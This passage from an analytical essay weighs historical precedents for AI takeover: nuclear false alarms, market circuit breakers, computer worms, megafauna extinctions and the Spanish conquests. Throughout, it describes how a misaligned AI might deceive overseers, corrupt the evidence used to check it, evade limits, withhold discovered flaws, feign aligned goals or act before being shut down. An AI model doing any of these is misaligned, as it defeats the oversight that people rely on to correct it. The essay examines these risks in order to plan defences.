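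On B-59, in Colorado and in Petrov's bunker, somebody could compare the alarming signal with other evidence. None of the false signals was meant to deceive. Clouds caused one, and the training scenario that caused another did not interfere with the radars that exposed it. A misaligned AI system capable of deceiving its overseers might try to corrupt both the signal and the evidence used to check it.

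### What 81 quiet years prove

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of 81 years without a war is then (1 − *p*)^81. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

At 95% confidence, therefore, the record since August 1945 rules out only an annual risk above about 3.6%. If the risk really were 3.6%, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be

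1 − (1 − 0.036)^100 ≈ 0.97.

Lower rates fit the record better, but several very different ones fit it reasonably well:

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without war | Chance of at least one war in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | almost 100% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

The first row is evidence against confident pessimism. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Anyone who believed the risk was that high should have changed their mind by now. But eighty years without nuclear war is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as it is if the risk is 1%. That is weak evidence for the lower figure, even though a 1% annual risk would probably lead to a nuclear war within a century and a 0.1% risk probably would not.

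The 3.6% figure is an upper limit on *p*. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, gives an estimate of 1 in 83, or 1.2% a year. That is arguably too high, because few people would start out thinking a 90% annual risk as plausible as a 1% risk.

A more serious difficulty is that the risk has varied. October 1962 was far more dangerous than an ordinary month in the 1990s. If nearly all the danger comes in crises, the sample is much smaller than 81. Suppose there have been ten crises that could have led to nuclear war. At the same 95% confidence, getting through all ten is compatible with a chance of war as high as 26% in each.

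Near misses can fill some of this gap, but people interpret them differently. A pessimist can cite B-59 as evidence that war nearly started by accident, while an optimist can answer that the order was not carried out and that the checks worked in 1979 and 1983. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how often a captain in Savitsky's position would have fired, which we can't learn from archives.

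### The anthropic shadow

A record without catastrophes can also mislead because some catastrophes would have left nobody to observe them. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes this selection effect, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. People can't find a recent disaster in the geological record if it would have prevented people from existing, so counting past disasters may underestimate how often they happen.

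Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* the chance that observers remain if it does. Among all the possible histories that still have observers at the end, the share that contain a catastrophe is

*PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. If observers always survive it, half of those who look back will find it in their past. If they survive it only 10% of the time, the share drops to 9%. If they never survive it, no one who looks back will find it in their past, however likely it was.

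Even a nuclear war that caused a worldwide famine and killed billions would almost certainly leave survivors who knew it had happened, so *Q* is close to 1 and the years without nuclear war since 1945 are real evidence. One could argue that *Q* should reflect the number of observers left. If a war killed 60% of humanity, *Q* would then be 0.4, and the share in the example would be 29% instead of 50%. That distortion is noticeable but far smaller than for an event that kills everyone, and for the use of a single bomb it is negligible.

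In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the effect biases estimates of risk in the way its proponents claim. One reason for doubt is that people are more likely to survive in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so their survival is some evidence of safety.

For AI takeover, the question will become pressing only once AI systems are capable of taking over. If a takeover would kill everyone, people might then live through many years of powerful AI and see nothing go wrong, whether the yearly risk was large or small.

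### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can visit. SIPRI puts the world's stocks at 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced computer chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) think governments could use this bottleneck, but they note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a trained model can leak. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen model can be copied and run as many times as the available computers allow. Baker (2023), whom Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful and thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could be as manageable as it was for nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and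 prepare early.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation for AI in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments could stop capable AI from spreading only through increasingly harsh measures. They also fear that if everyone relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect everybody. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is one of the better reasons for optimism about nuclear governance, but if they are right, it gives little reason to expect that the spread of AI can be limited too.

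Governments built and owned the bomb from the beginning, whereas private companies lead AI development. Governments also had Hiroshima as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. After August 1945, nobody had to argue that the bomb worked. Several authors in Hatz's review observe that there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

Nuclear peace has also depended on deterrence between humans. American and Soviet leaders both had cities to lose, and each side knew it. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose a version for AI called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This might well restrain the governments that decide whether to build such a system, but it would not deter a misaligned system that already exists. That system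 might care about nothing that anyone could threaten, or it might expect people to shut it down and act before they did.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that the weapons do not plan. Thousands of warheads have sat in silos and submarines for decades, and the people guarding them had to worry about accidents, thieves and each other, but not about the warheads trying to escape. The record is therefore good evidence about whether people can restrain themselves and their rivals, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can restrain a technology that pursues its own aims.

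Some differences between nuclear weapons and AI favour the optimists. A president can start a nuclear war in minutes with a single order, while an AI takeover might require many steps, any of which people could notice. Nuclear weapons are useful only as a threat, so their owners keep them ready to fire, whereas companies want AI that does what customers ask. These are reasons to expect that people would have more chances to correct mistakes than Petrov had, provided that AI systems cannot hide the early steps.

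Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite the differences, because it provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These can all help people decide what to do about AI without assuming that it will turn out as well as nuclear weapons have so far.

### Nuclear power as the better analogy

Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for accidents with otherwise harmless AI products and think nuclear power is the right one. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. A reactor accident mostly hurts the country where it happens, and public anger held the industry back in many places. They expect careless use of AI to hurt mainly the country that allows it too, so they see no straightforward reason for governments to compete by lowering safety standards.

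The history of reactors fits this fairly well. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators set up an institute to raise standards and share incident reports. Chernobyl fits less well, because its fallout spread across much of Europe in 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government admitted there had been an accident. But even then, engineers could find the cause and modify the other reactors of the same type.

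Nuclear power, like boilers and aircraft, is thus a case of learning from accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it only in their argument about accidents. They treat catastrophic misalignment separately, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made now can show whether one will happen.

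The distinction helps in deciding what to study, but a speculative risk can still be large. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though the true chance of impact might have been zero, and they had seven years to respond if it turned out to be on course to hit Earth.

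## Automated trading and computer attacks: harm at machine speed

Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to judge a false alarm, but in financial markets and computer networks, machines can do serious damage before anyone has read the first warning. People still oversee these systems, mostly by deciding in advance when a machine must stop and by fixing weaknesses before attackers use them. Both fields have had expensive failures, but society has recovered from all of them.

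### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the futures regulator (the CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened next.

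The program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume, measured over the previous minute, whatever the price. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling them, often to one another. That raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the program responded by selling faster. The price fell 3% in four minutes. In the 15 seconds or so after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and the buy orders still waiting had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

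At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told a Senate committee that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. The rule exists to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. The pause gave buyers time to enter orders. According to CME Group, the price then rose more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in three minutes. The company had an interest in praising its safeguard, but the regulators also found that prices steadied when trading resumed.

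The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff then had to decide whether to restart them. Unlike the exchange's pause, which stopped everyone at once, these shutdowns protected individual firms but took buyers out of the market. So few buyers were left that some sell orders were filled at a penny, by bids meant only as placeholders. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from what they had been moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had recovered by 3:00.

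The pause worked even though nobody yet knew what had caused the crash. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

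### Circuit breakers

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. For a large company's shares, the band usually extends 5% on either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If the market is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. More than 90% of the time, the market moves off the edge within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

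The new system worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and the bands set off well over a thousand halts. Trading in some securities stopped repeatedly because they kept reopening at inaccurate prices. Markets Media reported that the rules occasionally prevented a security from recovering after a sharp drop. Since 2017, trading in a halted share has resumed only after its main exchange has held an auction to find a realistic price. The SEC made the system permanent in 2019 and approved a plan for regular public reports on how well it works.

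The width of the bands is a compromise between blocking trades at absurd prices and letting prices move when there is good reason. In 2019 the SEC approved narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the trading day, although the exchanges' data suggested that this might quadruple the number of times shares hit the limit. The exchanges expected traders to adapt, and promised to check whether they did.

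Separate rules, dating from 1988, stop the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. Fear of COVID-19 set off four such halts in March 2020. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% line one second after the opening bell. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers, concluded that the halts had worked as intended. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that they made prices more volatile just after trading resumed, but also encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall. The halt on 16 March gave people time to think, but the pandemic still worried them, and the index closed 12% down.

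### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC traced the loss to a technician who had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code that no longer tracked whether it had completed an order, so it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

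Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up, but the screen did not display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the faulty old code as well.

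The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The firm accumulated positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the faulty server in about a second. An SEC rule had required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind since the previous year. Knight, which had by then merged with a rival, paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

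### Limits set in advance

If a machine does damage at a rate *v* and people need a time *t* to stop it, the damage is about *v* × *t*. People can shorten *t* only so far, and Knight's engineers managed to raise *v* while they were looking for the fault. A limit that stops the machine automatically once the damage reaches *K* changes the total to

min(*v* × *t*, *K*).

With such a limit, a faster machine reaches *K* sooner but does not do more damage. People can choose *K* slowly and carefully, long before they need it.

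Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of arrangement in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that few real tasks demand superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In many reactors, for example, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When instruments detect a dangerous reading, the protection system cuts the current, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. The rods also drop if the power fails.

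Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar circuit breakers and fail-safes for AI, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. These controls could work very well for an AI agent that makes payments, because a bank could cap its daily transfers without understanding how it reasons. The flash crash supports this approach, because a simple rule stopped the fall years before prosecutors charged Sarao.

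But exchanges can measure prices and brokers can count their shares, while nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to taking control. It might gain influence through thousands of actions, each well within its limits. Knight's server also did nothing to avoid the firm's controls, whereas an AI system with information about a limit might search for a way around it, as dishonest traders do. And an AI company would often be limiting its own most profitable product, whereas exchanges set limits for firms they don't own.

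### Worms and response teams

Computer security is a closer match for an AI takeover because attackers study the defences. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. He apparently meant no harm, but a design mistake made the worm copy itself so often that the machines became extremely slow. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Researchers at several universities analysed the worm and sent out repairs within about a day, but many sites could not receive them because they had disconnected from the network for protection.

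Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the defence against future attacks. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 the teams formed an international association to share warnings. A court convicted Morris and gave him probation, community service and a fine.

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread too fast for any response team. David Moore and colleagues, who measured its spread, found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate a worm could go from one computer to 75,000, roughly the number that Slammer infected, in

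8.5 × log₂ 75,000 ≈ 138 seconds.

Slammer took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable computers, slowed by its own traffic, which clogged the network. Cash machines stopped working, airlines cancelled flights, and a safety display went blank for hours at an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor was already shut down. Network operators blocked the worm's traffic within hours. The damage could have been much worse if the worm had carried instructions to destroy data. Microsoft had published a patch six months before the attack, but many owners had not installed it.

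Slammer and other worms of the time pushed companies to put defences in place before an attack began. Microsoft began releasing security updates on a monthly schedule in 2003, and the next year it turned on the Windows firewall by default. Large worm outbreaks became less common but did not end. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked up computers in British hospitals that had not installed a two-month-old update. A young researcher stopped its spread, largely by accident, by registering a web address that acted as an off switch.

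### Bug-finding machines

Defenders also learned to look for weaknesses automatically. In the late 1980s Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard programs, and roughly a quarter or more crashed or froze. Engineers developed this into "fuzzing", in which a computer tries enormous numbers of inputs and records which cause a failure. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software since 2016, and by 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws.

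In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue against restricting AI models. They point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, since no person could test software on that scale. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals. But defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools mostly made software safer. Since society has already absorbed superhuman bug-finding, they question whether language models call for extraordinary measures.

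The essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises Kapoor and Narayanan's original argument as among the best and wisest writing on AI, and agrees that AI has so far affected the economy as a normal technology would. He also accepts that contests between attack and defence, such as guns against armour, have normally reached a new balance without destroying the world. But he doubts that this will hold for a technology that may learn to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he worries most about dangerous abilities that emerge unexpectedly, even to developers, and thinks these justify stopping companies from selling some products.

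Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they want. They recall that in the 1990s the American government feared criminals would use encryption, so it restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. The restrictions did not last, and encryption made online banking possible. They also believe a ban would gain little time, because rivals can match the best AI models within months. They would rather spend money on resilience, for instance by paying experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids.

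Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier transitions did harm, as when teenagers brought down some of the biggest commercial websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also admit that the American government has done little to improve resilience, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. This admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge. If governments find resilience too difficult to build, the fact that it works in theory gives little reason to expect that institutions will adapt in time.

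The few months a restriction might gain could also be more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Suppose defenders get a new bug-finding model four months before attackers do, and a typical organisation takes six months to find and repair its flaws. Attackers then have two months to exploit those flaws instead of six. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But Slammer's victims had six months to install a patch and had not done so.

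### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026, five months after the exchange, tested both positions. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had to repair two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders take over a website's server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws were more than ten years old. Researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody repaired them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 a security team called Calif, working with AI, showed that attackers could exploit them and told the PHP Foundation.

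Attackers were quick too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and that many more followed soon afterwards. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their websites, and Japanese banks took services offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded.

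Some attacks did succeed later. The monitoring service OffSeq lists confirmed break-ins, including some on security equipment made by Palo Alto Networks, and says that millions of servers are still vulnerable. Whittaker nevertheless judged at the end of October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", as people did about the year 2000 bug after programmers had fixed it.

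The outcome favours Kapoor and Narayanan. Researchers on the defenders' side produced a working attack and reported it, and thousands of organisations patched or disconnected their systems without any government restricting AI. But the episode exposes a gap in their comparison with fuzzers. Defenders had had fuzzers for years, and some people had noticed the bugs, but websites were protected because nobody knew how to turn those bugs into an attack. That step used to require rare human skill, and AI now makes it easier. Software makers may have to repair thousands of old bugs they had considered harmless.

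Many of those makers have little money. CIRCL's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* describes a 2024 audit that found 27 problems in PHP but covered only the most critical code because the budget was too small. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about one of the October bugs since 2024. A larger budget might have prevented the emergency at far less cost than taking banks offline.

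### Adversaries and tools

Computer security is better evidence about AI takeover than boilers or aircraft are, because its defenders have faced opponents who learn. For nearly forty years attackers have responded to better defenses with new methods, yet the internet has become useful enough that billions of people do their banking online. This is some evidence against the claim that people can only make things safe when the hazard doesn't adapt.

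Until recently, though, the attackers were people, or programs carrying out people's plans. Most criminals want the internet to keep working because they profit from it, and governments usually have too much to lose to attack without restraint. Human hackers also need sleep and can be arrested. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were an early exception, but their aim was limited. An AI system trying to take over would have no reason to leave its victims able to recover.

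Defenders could also trust their tools. A fuzzer has no aims, and when it reports a flaw, an engineer can run the same input and watch the program crash. An AI system that searches for flaws can help far more, but a misaligned one might leave some out of its report. Engineers can check the flaws it reports much more easily than they can find the ones it leaves out.

One way to estimate what is missing is to use two tools and compare their results. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the total is about

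*a* × *b* / *c*.

If one list has 60 flaws, the other has 50 and 30 appear on both, the estimate is 100 flaws in total. This assumes that the tools miss flaws independently. If both tools were copies of the same misaligned model and withheld the same 20 flaws, the true total would be 120, but the estimate would still be 100. Defenders would do better to combine models from different companies with older fuzzers and human reviewers, because their omissions are less likely to match.

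## When one side is more capable: extinct species, conquered empires and hired experts

Boilers, CFCs and computer worms cannot outthink the people trying to control them, so people who fear an AI takeover look for precedents in encounters between unequal parties. The weaker side has often done badly. Humans probably wiped out most of the largest land animals, and a few hundred Spaniards brought down two American empires. But patients, clients and presidents depend on doctors, lawyers and generals who know far more than they do, and most come to no harm.

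### The extinction of large animals

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more. In the Americas the extinctions began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued in places until about 5,000 years ago. The extinctions in Madagascar followed about 1,000 years ago, and those in New Zealand about 600 years ago. *Regional patterns of postglacial changes in the Palearctic mammalian diversity* puts the loss of large animals at 80% in South America and 69% in North America, but only 37% in northern Eurasia and 25% in Africa.

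The pattern of these extinctions is the main evidence that humans were responsible. The extinctions followed people around the world and hit large animals, which breed slowly, while sparing most small animals and plants. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years and survived all the earlier ice ages there, which were at least as harsh. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared 177 extinctions across 229 countries and regions, and found that the history of human settlement explained 64% of the variation in losses, while climate change explained 20%.

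Some researchers still attribute the extinctions to climate, especially in North America. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate roughly how many people and animals were alive. It found that animal numbers fell when the climate cooled but showed no relation to human numbers. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) had analysed the same dates with a different statistical method, and linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Critics objected that no accurate measure of population exists for those years, and Stewart and colleagues (2022) defended their method in a reply.

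Evidence from Australia complicates both sides' arguments. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* rejects climate as the main cause, based on 659 fossil ages, but estimates that the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. Archaeologists have found no site there where people killed them. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that a cut in a kangaroo bone, which researchers once took as a sign of butchery, was probably made by someone collecting fossils long after the animal died.

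A long overlap does not clear the hunters, though. Suppose that births in a herd exceed natural deaths by 2% a year and hunters kill 2.1%. The population then shrinks by 0.1% a year, and a million animals dwindle to one in about

ln(1,000,000) / 0.001 ≈ 13,800 years.

Herds would have shrunk by about 5% over a hunter's lifetime, so people could have caused the extinction without intending it or even noticing. Humans were very likely the main cause worldwide, because cooling in North America cannot explain the extinctions in New Zealand 600 years ago, but how much humans contributed on each continent is still uncertain.

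The animals had thousands of years to respond, but in most places this did not help them, because they could not work out what was happening or act together. This suggests that slow change is not reassuring in itself. Africa's animals fared better, perhaps because they adapted as the human ancestors they lived alongside slowly became better hunters. If so, people who live with gradually improving AI may fare better than people who meet a superintelligence suddenly. But Africa's most vulnerable species may have died out earlier, or disease may have kept human numbers down there.

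### Why the species comparison appeals, and where it fails

The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the worry about AI takeover the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with forests. They can lose their habitat even if nobody hates them. Some forecasters start from this comparison when they estimate the chance of a takeover.

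The most obvious weakness of the comparison with mammoths is that mammoths did not make human beings. AI developers choose what their systems learn, reward the gentle ones and get rid of the dangerous ones, whereas mammoths did none of this to humans. Dogs may be a closer parallel, since people bred them from wolves over thousands of years and favoured the animals that obeyed. But dogs never became cleverer than their breeders, so we cannot tell from them whether a cleverer animal would stay obedient.

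Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, makes the best version of the objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that people's values already differ, so an AI system's values need not match anyone's exactly for the result to be tolerable. Programs that learn to draw human faces from examples almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned human values equally well might be close enough. Grace allows for one large exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the aims its developers want, and its real aims could then be almost anything.

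People worried about AI often reply with an example from biology. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but people who understand this still use contraception. Strong selection for one result gave them desires that stopped reliably producing it once circumstances changed. Unlike natural selection, developers can look for this problem and correct it. But they still select on the behaviour they can observe, which is why the pretending system in Grace's exception is so hard to rule out.

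Some animals have benefited from changes in human wishes that they did nothing to bring about. European bison numbers have grown more than 160-fold since the 1960s, largely because Europeans now want wild bison. Their recovery is evidence that a much weaker party with no control over the stronger one can do well, but only if the stronger one happens to care about it.

### Whether intelligence brings power

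The species comparison also assumes that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace doubts this. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he inherits the discoveries of millions of other people and lives in a society that coordinates their work. On this view, we should not expect an AI system slightly cleverer than a person to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann.

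Grace adds that intelligence is a weak predictor of power among living things. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a useful advantage but far from domination. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a trustworthy reputation, which people can refuse to give to AI. For example, if an AI system works for a company, its wages go to the company.

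One reply is that humans are too similar in ability for comparisons between them to reveal much. Grace responds that in chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be no larger. But chess ratings measure who wins at chess, so we can't use them to measure the gap between people and a superintelligence.

Her argument is strong against the idea that a single, slightly superhuman system could conquer the world from a laptop, but much weaker against the idea that a large number of systems could do it together. AI can already read most of what people have written, and Grace herself thinks AI will probably be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. She says AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could presumably take over, while systems that together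 only slightly outdid von Neumann could not. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

She also points out that much of the case for expecting an AI takeover would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and achieve things no individual could, yet people mostly keep them under control. This is a good objection to any argument that infers catastrophe just from an AI being powerful and misaligned. However, companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or inform on their employers.

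One company did take over a country. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. Clive had persuaded the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, to betray his own side. The company was soon collecting Bengal's taxes. Parliament eventually brought the company under control and ended its rule in 1858, but Parliament sat in London, where the company had never ruled. The people of Bengal could not control the company, and they passed from its rule to the British government's.

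### Cortés and Pizarro

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argues that small groups have conquered huge populations with only a moderate advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives the figures as 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000.

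Cortés entered the Aztec capital as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to govern through him. The Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fled with heavy losses. Cortés then organised an uprising with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. When he attacked again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. The city fell after a siege of about three months.

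Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. The Spaniards later ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. He escaped, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards completed the conquest only in 1572.

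Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Several of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

#### Technology and experience

Steel, horses and gunpowder helped the Spaniards, but armoured men could still be killed and powder ran short. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the necessary experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations. The Inca emperor Atahualpa had never dealt with people who would kidnap a ruler under a promise of peace.

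If he is right, an AI system would not need miraculous weapons to take over, only better judgement than its opponents about whom to deceive and when. It would have no experience of taking over a world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. People have an advantage that Atahualpa lacked, because they can read about Cortés and have discussed AI takeover for decades. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, Japanese leaders already knew how Britain had defeated China. Japan was badly outgunned, but it made concessions, bought time and modernised without losing its independence.

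#### Disease

The biggest dispute is over how much smallpox contributed. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the disease as much weight in the fall of Tenochtitlan as Spanish arms and strategy. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought a war against each other. Europeans had far less success in the interior of Africa until the late nineteenth century, partly because diseases there killed them.

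Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor captive, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that Albuquerque succeeded without it. He argues that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. His critics answer that a society in which most people have died or fallen ill fights at less than a tenth of its strength, because its leaders are dead and nobody is bringing in the harvest.

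The critics have the stronger argument about Peru, where the epidemic had set off the war that Pizarro exploited. To the extent that disease decided the outcome, the conquests are weaker evidence that a small advantage in skill is enough. They would then be relevant to AI mainly as a warning about what an AI system could do with an engineered pathogen, or during a crisis it had not caused.

#### Local allies

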